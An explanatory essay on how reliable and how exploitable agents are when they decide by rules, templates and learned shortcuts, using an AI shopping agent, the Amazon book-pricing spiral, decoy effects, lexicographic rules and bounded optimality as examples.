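# How reliable and how exploitable are artificial agents that act by rules, templates and learned shortcuts?

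## What is a rule-based policy, and what does exploiting one mean?

A rule-based policy chooses actions by applying a written rule, reusing a stored plan, or responding to a cue that accompanied success in training, rather than by working out the value of every option. Thermostats and many pricing programs work this way. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied agents with such policies since at least the 1950s, mostly to find out how much an agent loses by not calculating, and whether another party who knows the rule can take advantage of it.

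Two pricing programs on Amazon provide a simple example. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described how a postdoc in his biology laboratory went to buy a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page and found that once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

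One full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. In general, if one seller charges *a* times the other's price and the other charges *b* times the first's, a starting price p₀ becomes p₀ × (ab)ⁿ after *n* rounds. The price shrinks towards zero if ab is below 1 and grows without limit if ab is above 1. At 27% a day, it doubles in just under three days. Early on, Eisen saw the more expensive copy reach $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23.7 million on 18 April. The next day, somebody had noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

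Both rules give sensible prices against a rival whose price is fixed. Profnath presumably wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. But because each program based its price on the other's, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% was enough to start the spiral, and neither program had a maximum price.

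### Policies, expected utility and three kinds of rule

A policy determines an agent's action from what the agent has observed. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) define it as a function from everything the agent has perceived to an action, and they distinguish this function from the program that computes it. Profnath's policy, for example, took one number as input and returned another.

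The usual standard of comparison is expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Our running example is an agent that buys goods for a user. The user wants a desk lamp that is worth $50 to them. An unknown seller asks $20, and the agent estimates a 90% chance that the lamp will arrive. If it arrives, the user is $30 better off, and if it doesn't, they are $20 worse off. The expected value is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−20) = $25. A reliable shop sells the same lamp for $28, a certain gain of $22, so the agent should buy from the unknown seller. If the chance of delivery were below 84%, it should buy from the shop instead.

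Money stands in for utility here. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the full theory, in which the values measure how desirable the agent finds each outcome and the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ), where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(s) is the agent's confidence that *s* is the true state, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

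An agent can skip this sum in several ways. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, such as "buy the cheapest lamp with at least four stars". It is written down, so anyone with access can read it. A template is a stored plan or response with blanks, such as "search for [item], filter by [delivery date], choose the brand from last time, pay with the saved card". The agent retrieves it when a request looks familiar and fills in the details. A learned shortcut is a link from a cue to an action, which the agent acquired because the cue predicted success in training. If lamps with a "best seller" badge mostly turned out well in training, the agent may end up choosing lamps by their badge. The developers didn't write that rule and may not know it exists.

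### Bounded agents and satisficing

Designers build agents this way mainly to save time and computation. Every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory or computation. Russell and Subramanian argue that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. Their example is a chess program that would eventually pick the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose aiming instead for bounded optimality, which a program achieves if it does as well in its environment as any program could on the same machine. The designer then optimises the program rather than each individual move.

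The economist Herbert Simon had earlier studied a simpler procedure called satisficing, in which an agent takes the first option that is good enough. The agent sets an aspiration level in advance, such as a price under $30 and at least four stars for a lamp, then looks at listings one by one and stops at the first that meets it.

The amount of searching this takes depends on how good the options are, and hardly at all on how many there are. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simulated a version with a million options whose utilities ran from 0 to 1 along the curve x². Their agent accepts or rejects each option with a probability that depends on its utility, and extra searching improved its results by less and less. Suppose a simpler agent takes the first option above a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.81, one option in ten qualifies, so the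 agent looks at ten on average and ends up with a utility of about 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.98, one in a hundred qualifies, and the utility rises to about 0.99. Checking all million options would add only about 0.01 more.

An adversary could also exploit an agent that inspects its options in a fixed order by rearranging them, which is partly why Ortega and colleagues draw the options at random. The shopping agent follows the order of the search page, so a seller who gets a barely acceptable lamp to the top of that page sells it to every satisficer that reads downwards.

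### Procedure and behaviour

"Rule-based" describes how an agent works internally, and two agents that work differently can have the same policy. For example, one might multiply out probabilities for every lamp while the other looks up the answer in a precomputed table. Bales therefore separates the claim that a system calculates expected utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did.

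The weaker claim is empty unless something restricts the utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah constructs a utility function for any policy by setting U(h, a) to 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and to 0 otherwise. The policy collects 1 at every step and any other policy collects less, so it maximises this utility. The bookseller programs therefore maximise a utility function of this kind, as would an agent that bought lamps by rolling dice, provided the history includes the dice rolls.

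Behavior that looks absurd can also be consistent with a utility function. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot back for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies. But the agent has made no mistake if its utility function ranks a banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3.

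So the contrast between maximising and following rules is meaningful only when utility depends on outcomes, meaning which goods and how much money the user ends up with. Under that restriction, the fruit trader has simply lost three cents. Bales points out that the restriction has to plausibly describe the system in question, which is hard to know for a hypothetical future AI. (Probabilities need restricting too, or odd beliefs can justify any choice.) The difficulty is much smaller for an agent that shops on someone's behalf, because the user cares about the lamp and the bill, not the order of the agent's clicks.

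If utility is tied to outcomes, we can distinguish an agent that chooses by outcomes from one that follows cues by changing the value of an outcome, keeping the cues the same, and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose the shopping agent has learned to order toner whenever the printer reports a low level, and the user mentions that they are giving the printer away tomorrow. The printer still reports low toner, but more toner is now worthless to the user. An agent that chooses by outcomes will stop ordering it, while one that follows the cue will order another cartridge.

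Psychologists have run this outcome-value test on animals for decades and call it outcome devaluation. In the experiments that *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews, going back to Adams and Dickinson in 1981, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill and counts the presses while the lever delivers nothing. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. A study of mice, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, controlled for fullness. Each mouse had 45 minutes with a flavoured drink before each of two tests, once with the flavour it had worked for and once with a different one. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

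*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a machine version, with one copy of an agent trained briefly and an identical copy trained at length. It also gives two reasons to interpret the result carefully. An agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone is little evidence of the mechanism behind it. An agent may also fail because it has a poor record of which response earns which outcome, rather than because it has a strong habit. Written rules raise a third problem, because a rule can contain a clause for exactly the change under test ("unless the user is giving the printer away"). Passing once is therefore weak evidence, and it is better if the agent also passes on changes that no designer had in mind.

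*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a related test for language-model agents. It checks whether the final action changes in the right direction when a decisive fact changes, and also whether it stays the same when only irrelevant cues change. The test scores the action against a hidden target and ignores the agent's explanation, which is sensible because an agent can describe a situation correctly and still take the wrong action.

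### Good rules and good acts

An agent that fails the outcome-value test is not necessarily a bad one. In *Rule Rationality* (2017), the game theorist Robert Aumann distinguishes act-rational agents, which pick the best act in each situation, from rule-rational agents, which pick, for each kind of situation, a rule that is best on the whole, though not necessarily every time. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split $100 with a stranger they will never meet again. If the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. Offers of 80–20 are usually refused, even though refusing means giving up $20. But a rule of not letting people take advantage of you works well over a lifetime of dealings with people who remember, and pride and the feeling of insult lead people to follow it.

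His explanation is evolutionary. Selection favors rules that work in common situations, and these rules "may work poorly in exceptional or contrived scenarios", according to *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019). Training artificial agents is roughly similar, because it rewards what succeeds in the training situations.

The word "contrived" matters a great deal for artificial agents because people who profit from a rule's exceptional cases can make them more frequent. Suppose the shopping agent makes a hundred purchases, and its four-star rule picks badly in three of them, losing $10 each time, or $30 in all. Comparing every listing properly would avoid those losses but cost 50 cents of computation per purchase, or $50 in all, so the rule is the better choice. This assumes that the three bad cases turn up by chance. If sellers learn the rule and start manufacturing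 four-star ratings, three bad purchases can become thirty, and the same rule now costs $300.

### Three senses of exploitation

Writers use "exploit" for at least three different things, and an agent can be safe from one and wide open to another.

In the strictest sense, an agent is exploitable if it would accept a set of bets or trades that together cause it a loss whatever happens, which is called a sure loss. A set of bets that does this, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, is a Dutch book. A series of trades that leaves the agent with what it had and less money, like the fruit swaps, is a money pump. Bales uses "exploitable" only in this sense. A sure loss does not require someone to exploit the agent, since, as he notes, events alone can lead an agent with badly ordered preferences through the same losing sequence.

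Game theorists more often mean the best-response gap, which is how much more than the game's equilibrium value an opponent who knows the policy can win from it. The equilibrium value is what the opponent would get if both sides played strategies that neither could improve on by changing alone. For example, a rival who knew the rule behind profnath's program could have posted a price of $10, waited for the daily update to lower profnath's price to $9.98, and bought a new copy of a book whose cheapest used copies cost $35.54. This assumes the program had no minimum price, as it evidently had no maximum. Eisen and the people he talked to began to think about how to profit from prices they could predict to five digits. The loss depends on a rival working out the rule and acting on it, so it is not a sure loss.

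Steering means changing an agent's choice through cues that do not change the value of the options to the person it serves. For example, a seller adds a badge to a lamp, moves it up the page or rewrites its description, and the agent now buys it even though the lamp itself has not changed. This reverses the outcome-value test, since the cues change while the values stay fixed. Steering can work even on agents with well-ordered preferences. An expected-utility maximiser that reads a forged review, and has no reason to doubt it, will recalculate and buy the wrong lamp. Bales argues more broadly that people mostly take advantage of one another through false information, better knowledge or economic power, and that well-ordered preferences protect against none of these.

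An ordinary mistake fits none of the three definitions. Suppose the agent misreads centimetres as inches and buys a lamp that is far too small. The user loses money, but no set of trades guaranteed the loss, since another listing would have been fine. No opponent profited from studying the agent's policy, and nobody altered a cue to cause the purchase. (The lamp that the stranger failed to deliver was not even a mistake, because at 90% it was a good bet.) The misreading becomes a way to exploit the agent once a seller can predict it, set up the conditions for it and gain from it, for instance by listing miniature lamps without units. Bales similarly says that a sure loss requires others to know about the flaw, want to use it and have the means. The $23.7 million book met only the first of these conditions. The error was predictable to five digits, but it cost neither seller anything beyond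 the sales they might have made at a normal price.

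## How does a rule settle a tradeoff?

A shopping agent faces a tradeoff when it has to choose between two lamps that are each better in some respect. Suppose the brass lamp has 4.7 stars, costs $38 and arrives in five days, and the steel lamp has 4.4 stars, costs $28 and arrives in two.

The standard way to compare options is a weighted sum. Each option gets a score U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, where the x's are its attributes and the w's are how much each attribute matters. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which is how much of one attribute makes up for losing a unit of another. Suppose a full star is worth $20 to the user and avoiding a day of waiting is worth $1. The brass lamp then scores 20 × 4.7 − 38 − 5 = 51 and the steel lamp scores 20 × 4.4 − 28 − 2 = 58. The brass lamp's extra 0.3 stars are worth $6, less than the $10 and three days that the steel lamp saves.

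Four other rules can settle the same choice without an exchange rate between every pair of attributes. In the formulas, price and waiting time count as negative numbers, so a higher number is always better.

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Take the largest w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ | Steel, 58 to 51 |
| Lexicographic, rating first | Find the first attribute on which the options differ and take the better one | Brass |
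| Counting | Take the option that is better on more attributes | Steel, two to one |
| Minimum thresholds | Take any option with xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i (here 4 stars, $40, one week) | Whichever the agent sees first |
| Hard constraint | Take the largest U among options with xⱼ ≥ cⱼ (here a $35 limit) | Steel, since brass is over the limit |

The lexicographic rule is named after the way dictionaries order words, and its result depends on which attribute comes first. If price came first, it would choose the steel lamp. Counting ignores the size of each difference, so the steel lamp would still win two to one if it had a single star and were only a cent cheaper and an hour faster. The threshold rule, which is Simon's satisficing, makes the choice itself, while a constraint only removes options and leaves another rule to choose among the rest.

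Some rules combine counting with ranking by importance. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) studies one that counts pros and cons at the highest level of importance and moves down a level only if the counts are equal. In its worked example, one strong con remains against each option, so the rule moves down a level. There, option b has three weak pros and option a has none, so b wins.

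Decision Science News' *Strategies for decision making* rates the mental effort of the weighted sum as very high. Software can do the arithmetic easily, but finding out the weights is difficult because most users have never worked out how many dollars a star is worth to them.

An agent can also behave as if it had an exchange rate that nobody wrote down. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, estimated one from what language models chose to say about things like a friend's bad cake. Each model read how many stars out of five the speaker would give the cake, then picked one of eight phrases. The researchers fitted a weighted sum with three terms: how well the phrase informs the listener, how good it makes them feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.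 Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instructions shifted people's. The fitted weights predicted unseen answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly drawn weights, which are a weak baseline. Even a much better fit would not show that the models compute a weighted sum, because a lexicographic rule can make the same choices.

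### When the order of importance is enough

This is clearest with yes/no attributes. Suppose each lamp scores 1 or 0 on three attributes, listed in order of importance: at least 4.5 stars, under $30, and delivery within three days. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that the lexicographic rule and the weighted sum always agree if each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as an example.

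A weighted sum picks the same lamp as the lexicographic rule when each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it. At the first attribute on which two lamps differ, one lamp gains that attribute's full weight, and the other can then gain at most the sum of the later weights, which is smaller. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, because 4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 do not, because 3 < 2 + 2. With these weights, a lamp with only a good rating, (1,0,0), scores 3, and one that is cheap and fast but badly rated, (0,1,1), scores 4. The weighted sum therefore picks the second lamp, while the lexicographic rule still picks the first.

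If a weight equals the sum of the later ones, as with 2, 1 and 1, the two lamps in this pair tie on the weighted sum, and the lexicographic rule picks one of them. The rule therefore never picks a worse lamp if each weight is at least the sum of the later ones, but its choices are certain to match those of the weighted sum only if each weight is strictly larger.

With three attributes, disagreements are rare. There are eight possible lamps, which make 28 pairs. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, went through all the pairs, assuming that the first attribute matters more than the second and the second more than the third. In 19 pairs, one lamp is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one (simple dominance), so any positive weights give the same answer. In eight more, the order of the weights settles the choice, whatever their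 sizes. Only the choice between (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) depends on the sizes of the weights.

Counting never picks the worse lamp in those eight pairs, but it ties in six of them. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore tried a hybrid that counts first and breaks ties lexicographically. The hybrid gets all 28 pairs right when the first weight is smaller than the other two together, and makes one mistake when the first weight is larger.

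The eight pairs are examples of cumulative dominance. One option cumulatively dominates another if, when their attributes are added up from most to least important, its running total is never behind and is ahead at least once. For example, *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) compares (1,0,1) with (0,1,1). The running totals are 1, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 2, so the first option dominates.

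Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, shows why this works by rewriting the weighted sum. If Δᵢ is the first option's lead on attribute i, its total lead with three attributes is

(w₁ − w₂)Δ₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + w₃(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃).

When the weights are positive and decreasing, each running total is multiplied by a positive factor, so the sum is positive if no running total is negative and at least one is positive. Şimşek's example is two piles of coins. The first has six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the second has three, five and one. The running totals are 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second, so someone who knew only how the coins rank in value could still pick the more valuable pile.

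A lexicographic rule always picks a cumulatively dominant option when there is one. Baucells Alibés and colleagues used this to calculate a minimum for how often the rule finds the best option, and a maximum for its average loss, without knowing the weights. They had in mind cases like a hiring committee whose members agree on which qualities matter most but not on how much weight to give each. Their calculations cover yes/no attributes that are independent or positively correlated. Şimşek found cumulative dominance in an average of 87% of pairs across 51 real datasets in yes/no form.

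According to *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, the guarantee holds only if an option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes. Suppose the second attribute is a smart bulb and the third is the hub the bulb needs. Then (0,1,1) may be worth more than (1,0,1), even though the running totals favour (1,0,1).

Graded attributes cause a different problem, because a lexicographic rule picks the option that leads on the first attribute, however small the lead. With weights 4, 2 and 1 and scores out of ten, it prefers a lead of 0.1 on the first attribute, worth 0.4, to a lead of 1 on the second, worth 2. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that this is the main flaw in such rules. Refusing to trade is unreasonable when the options barely differ on the first attribute, but there is a good case for the rule when such near-ties don't come up.

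### How a threshold creates a cycle

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who hires the more intelligent of two candidates unless their IQ scores are within 3 points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. This rule can produce choices that run in a circle, even though it seems sensible to ignore small differences when IQ scores are not perfectly reliable.

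Three options have scores for quality and speed: A is (1, 3), B is (2, 2) and C is (3, 1). Given any two of them, the agent chooses the one with higher quality if their quality scores differ by at least 2, and otherwise the faster one.

- A against B: quality differs by 1, so speed decides and A wins.
- B against C: quality differs by 1, so speed decides and B wins.
- C against A: quality differs by 2, so quality decides and C wins.

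No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If the agent compares A with B first and then the winner with C, it ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B, so anyone who controls the order of the comparisons can choose the winner. A trader could also try to charge the agent for each swap as it goes around the cycle.

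Tversky also proved that cycles can arise without a sharp threshold. He considered agents that compare two options attribute by attribute, apply an increasing function to each difference, and add the results. With three or more attributes, cycles are impossible only if every function is linear, which makes the procedure equivalent to a weighted sum. With two attributes, the functions can be nonlinear as long as they are the same apart from a change of units. An agent that compares three attributes this way and gives small differences disproportionately little weight must therefore have a cycle somewhere among the possible options, although a particular set of options may not contain one.

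Counting the attributes on which each option wins has the same weakness. Among the options (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2), the second beats the first on two of the three attributes, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two.

Tversky gives the example of a car buyer who sets out to buy the basic model for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference. A radio then adds $47 and power brakes add $64. Further extras bring the price to $2,593, and the buyer may realise that they would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for all the extras.

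Tversky also tried to produce cycles in the laboratory. Participants chose between gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the odds shown as sectors of a disc so that small differences were hard to see. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were adjacent in this range and the better odds when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Six of the eight then had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them a statistical test rejected consistent ordering at the 5% level. Most participants were confident that their choices had been consistent.

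Because he selected the participants for this pattern, the result doesn't indicate how common cycles are. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) note in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that unambiguous evidence of cycles in individuals is still lacking. In four newer studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes and that very few show the cycles predicted by one well-known threshold model. So it's doubtful that people follow the threshold rule. But an artificial agent programmed with the rule will have the A, B, C cycle, because the cycle follows from the rule itself.

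### Options that nobody chooses

A programmer could remove the cycle by comparing every option with the best one on the menu. The agent first drops any option whose quality is 2 or more below the best available, then takes the fastest of the rest. Every menu now has a definite winner, but adding C changes the agent's choice even though it doesn't pick C. The agent picks A when the menu has only A and B, but picks B when C is added, because A's quality is then too far below the best.

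Sellers can exploit this kind of dependence with a decoy, an option that is worse than another in every respect and makes that one look better. Suppose the shopping agent compares only rating and price, rescales each from 0 for the worst lamp on the page to 1 for the best, and weights rating at 0.4 and price at 0.6. With only the brass and steel lamps on the page, brass gets 1 for rating and 0 for price, steel gets 0 for rating and 1 for price, and steel wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

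Now the seller of the brass lamp lists a copper one with 4.6 stars for $58. It has a lower rating than the brass lamp and costs $20 more, so no sensible buyer would choose it. But it widens the range of prices on the page from $28–$38 to $28–$58. The $10 gap between brass and steel was the entire range and is now a third of it, which puts brass two-thirds of the way from the worst price to the best. Its score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.80, while steel stays at 0.60 and copper gets 0.27, so the agent buys the brass lamp.

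An agent with a simpler rule, such as buying the highest-rated lamp with a below-average price, can fail in the same way. With only the steel and brass lamps, the average price is $33 and only steel qualifies. The copper lamp raises the average to about $41, so brass also qualifies, and the agent buys it because its rating is higher.

Both agents fail because the standard they use to compare options depends on which options are for sale, and the first one fails even though it does a full calculation. The original weighted sum, with a star fixed at $20 and a day at $1, gives brass 51 and steel 58 no matter what else is for sale. A lexicographic rule without a threshold is also safe from this decoy, as is a fixed limit such as $35.

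### Values that people will not trade

So far the standard has been the weighted sum, which assumes that the user has an exchange rate, but people don't have one for some values. No discount would persuade someone with a severe nut allergy to buy a cake with nuts, and many vegetarians would refuse meat at any price. A hard constraint expresses such an aim correctly, whereas a large negative weight on meat would let the agent buy it if the discount were big enough.

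A strict lexicographic rule can also accurately describe what someone wants. It ranks all options without cycles, and the ranking doesn't depend on which other options are available. If the stakes are limited, the rule even gives the same choices as a high exchange rate. For example, if ratings come in steps of 0.1 and no lamp costs more than $100, an agent that values a full star at $1,001 makes the same choices between rating and price as one that always puts rating first.

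Tversky was sympathetic even to the threshold rule. He thought that when options are hard to evaluate and judgments contain errors, comparing attributes one at a time may work better than scoring each option separately, even if it occasionally produces a cycle. His reservation was that people who use such shortcuts assume that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", an assumption he designed his own gambles to violate.

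A constraint doesn't affect the choice among options that meet it, whereas a lexicographic rule, which gives one attribute strict priority, always selects the option with more of that attribute, however little the extra is worth. Refusals like the vegetarian's are therefore usually better written as constraints.

Risk complicates both constraints and lexicographic rules. Almost no cake is certain to be free of nuts, since factories share equipment, so a constraint of zero risk would rule out nearly every cake. The designer therefore has to pick an acceptable probability, such as one in a million, and the agent then treats every cake below that line as equally safe. Under a lexicographic rule that puts risk first, even tiny differences in risk decide almost every choice, because two cakes hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. The agent rarely considers price or taste.

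Under strict priority, the user can lose more as the gap on the lower-priority attribute grows. If the chosen option leads by Δ₁ on the first attribute and trails by Δ₂ on the second, and the user's weights are w₁ and w₂, the user loses w₂Δ₂ − w₁Δ₁ whenever that is positive. Suppose a tenth of a star is worth $2 to the user and the agent always puts rating first. Buying a lamp rated a tenth of a star higher loses the user $8 if it costs $10 more, and $998 if it costs $1,000 more. The maximum loss that Baucells Alibés and colleagues calculated doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every attribute runs from 0 to 1, and prices have no upper limit.

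A seller who knows the rule can therefore charge almost anything if their lamp has the highest rating on the page. A $35 limit would cap the loss, but the agent would still pay the full $35 for an extra tenth of a star and would refuse to pay $36 for a perfect lamp.

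## When is a rule as reliable as the calculation it replaces?

A simple rule can cost the user money, as when the shopping agent pays its full $35 limit for an extra tenth of a star. A calculation can too, if the agent uses the wrong numbers or finishes too late. A rule may therefore do as well as a calculation, either because it needs fewer numbers or because it takes less time.

### Bias and variance

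The weighted sums so far used weights that the user supplied. In practice an agent often has to estimate them from past purchases, usually by regression, a method that finds the weights that fit the past cases best. A different set of purchases would have given somewhat different weights. Bias is how far the estimates are from the truth on average, across all the sets of data that the agent might have had. Variance is how much they scatter from one set to another. Together they determine how wrong an estimate is likely to be:

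expected squared error = bias² + variance

Predictions about a new purchase also contain some randomness that no method can foresee.

Suppose the correct weights for rating and price are 0.6 and 0.4. One agent ignores its data and uses 0.5 for both. Its weight for rating is always 0.1 too low, so its squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. A second agent estimates the weight from n purchases, without bias but with a variance of 1/n. After 25 purchases, its expected squared error is 0.04, four times the first agent's. The second agent needs more than 100 purchases before its expected squared error is smaller than the first agent's.

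The same arithmetic applies to an investor who splits savings equally between two funds. Estimating a better split from past returns removes the bias of the equal split, but if the record is short, it adds more error through variance than it removes by eliminating the bias.

But statisticians can reduce variance without ignoring the data. Regularisation pulls an estimate part of the way towards a simple default. Suppose a third agent starts at 0.5 and moves only a fraction k of the way to the second agent's estimate. Its expected squared error is (1 − k)² × 0.01 + k² × 1/n. With 25 purchases and k = 0.2, that is 0.0064 + 0.0016 = 0.008, which is lower than the error of either of the other two agents.

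So a rule that beats plain regression can still lose to regularised regression. The best k depends on the true weights, which the agent doesn't know. Programmers usually pick k by cross-validation. They fit the weights to part of the data with several values of k and keep the value that best predicts the rest.

### Rules against regression on real data

The best-known rule in this debate is take-the-best, a lexicographic rule that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. An agent using it learns the order of attributes from experience. Suppose the better-rated lamp was the better buy in 80% of past pairs whose ratings differed, and the cheaper lamp was the better buy in 60% of pairs whose prices differed. The agent then compares ratings first. It has to estimate only the order of the attributes and which direction is better on each, so errors in the exact weights can't affect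 its choice.

Şimşek also used the 51 datasets from the count of cumulative dominance to measure how much accuracy such rules lose. The datasets covered subjects from medicine to sports and included the twenty that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used in 1999. The task was always to say which of two objects scores higher on some outcome, such as which of two houses will bring the higher return over ten years, given location, age and size. Each dataset had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes.

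Şimşek compared a lexicographic rule with a regularised regression, which was tested only on pairs not used to fit it. Regularisation raised the regression's accuracy by about 1% on average, and by as much as 19% in one dataset. The rule took the order and direction of its attributes from the regression. A second round used yes/no versions of the attributes, split at the median. The figures below are averages across the 51 datasets.

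| | Original attributes | Yes/no attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the regression | 79% | 74% |
| Pairs that simple dominance settles | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs that cumulative dominance settles | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs on which the rule and the regression agree | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the rule, as a share of the regression's | 93.5% | 97.6% |

The agreement is surprising because the fitted regressions seldom met the weight condition, under which each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones. On average only 17% met it, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1% did. But the condition guarantees agreement on every possible pair, which a rule doesn't need, because real datasets contain few pairs on which the exact weights matter. Even an agent that followed cumulative dominance where it applied and guessed at random everywhere else reached 98% of the regression's accuracy on yes/no attributes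 and 91% on the original attributes.

The yes/no figures make the rule look somewhat better by comparison, because splitting the attributes at the median discards information and lowered the regression's accuracy from 79% to 74%. The averages also hide some failures. In the worst dataset, the rule had only 51% of the regression's accuracy, no better than tossing a coin, though in the best one it beat the regression by 11%.

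Şimşek also took the rule's order of attributes from the regression, whereas take-the-best has to learn its own. The study therefore shows that a lexicographic rule with a good order adds little bias but, as Şimşek acknowledges, not how well an agent can learn that order from a small sample. A rule with a different order could do worse or better than the regression.

### Easy decisions in a hard game

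In Tetris, a player drops blocks of various shapes into a well and tries to fill rows, which then disappear. A program can score each possible placement with a weighted sum of features such as the height of the stack and the number of covered holes. If one placement leaves fewer holes and a lower stack than another, it scores better whatever the exact weights are.

According to *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016), a program can make most decisions in the game well without knowing a good scoring function, because simple dominance, cumulative dominance and agreement on the first differing feature are all common among the available placements. A learning program could use these patterns to discard bad placements before it has learned any weights.

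*Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate* proves that optimal play is NP-complete, even for a player who knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in a practical amount of time as the board grows. The paper also proves that getting close to the optimum is hard. These proofs are about the hardest boards that anyone could construct, so they don't contradict the 2016 study, which looked at decisions that come up in play.

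Easy decisions don't guarantee excellent play. In *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, Algorta and Şimşek (2019) concluded that existing programs fell far short of experts who play without time pressure. A rule that makes the same choices as a weighted sum also makes the same mistakes, such as those caused by features the programmer left out.

### The best program for a slow machine

Even an agent with perfect weights may be better off with a rule if calculating takes too long. The agent could instead work out how long to think about each decision. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed something like this in 1971, when he defined a kind of rationality as maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation.

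Working out how long to think also takes time. Suppose the shopping agent can spend 50 cents on computation to compare every lamp on a page. To find out whether that is worthwhile, it has to estimate how much a full comparison would save, and a good estimate may require looking at most of the lamps. It could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes computation too. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than the original decision. Approximate methods, such as policies that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, do work in practice, but they aren't guaranteed to be the best available.

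Bounded optimality avoids this problem because the designer chooses the program in advance. The bounded-optimal program is the program l with the largest V(l, M, E), the average utility that l achieves on machine M across a set of environments E.

They illustrate this with a machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can run several readers, and the slower ones are more accurate. Suppose a fast reader takes 2 seconds and gets 50% of postcodes right, a slow one takes 6 seconds and gets 90% right, and a letter the machine fails to read in time is worth nothing. The best program depends on what the designer knows about the deadline.

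If the next letter always arrives after 7 seconds, the machine should run only the slow reader. Running the fast one first would bring the total to 8 seconds, so the slow one would never finish. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the single most accurate reader that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by c, the best program is the single reader with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time. Here, the slow reader is better as long as c is less than 0.1.

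The result changes if the arrival time is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has.

- The fast reader alone finishes in time for 80% of letters, so it sorts 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% correctly.
- The slow reader alone finishes in time for 40% of letters, so it sorts 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% correctly.
- The fast reader followed by the slow one sorts 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 48% correctly.

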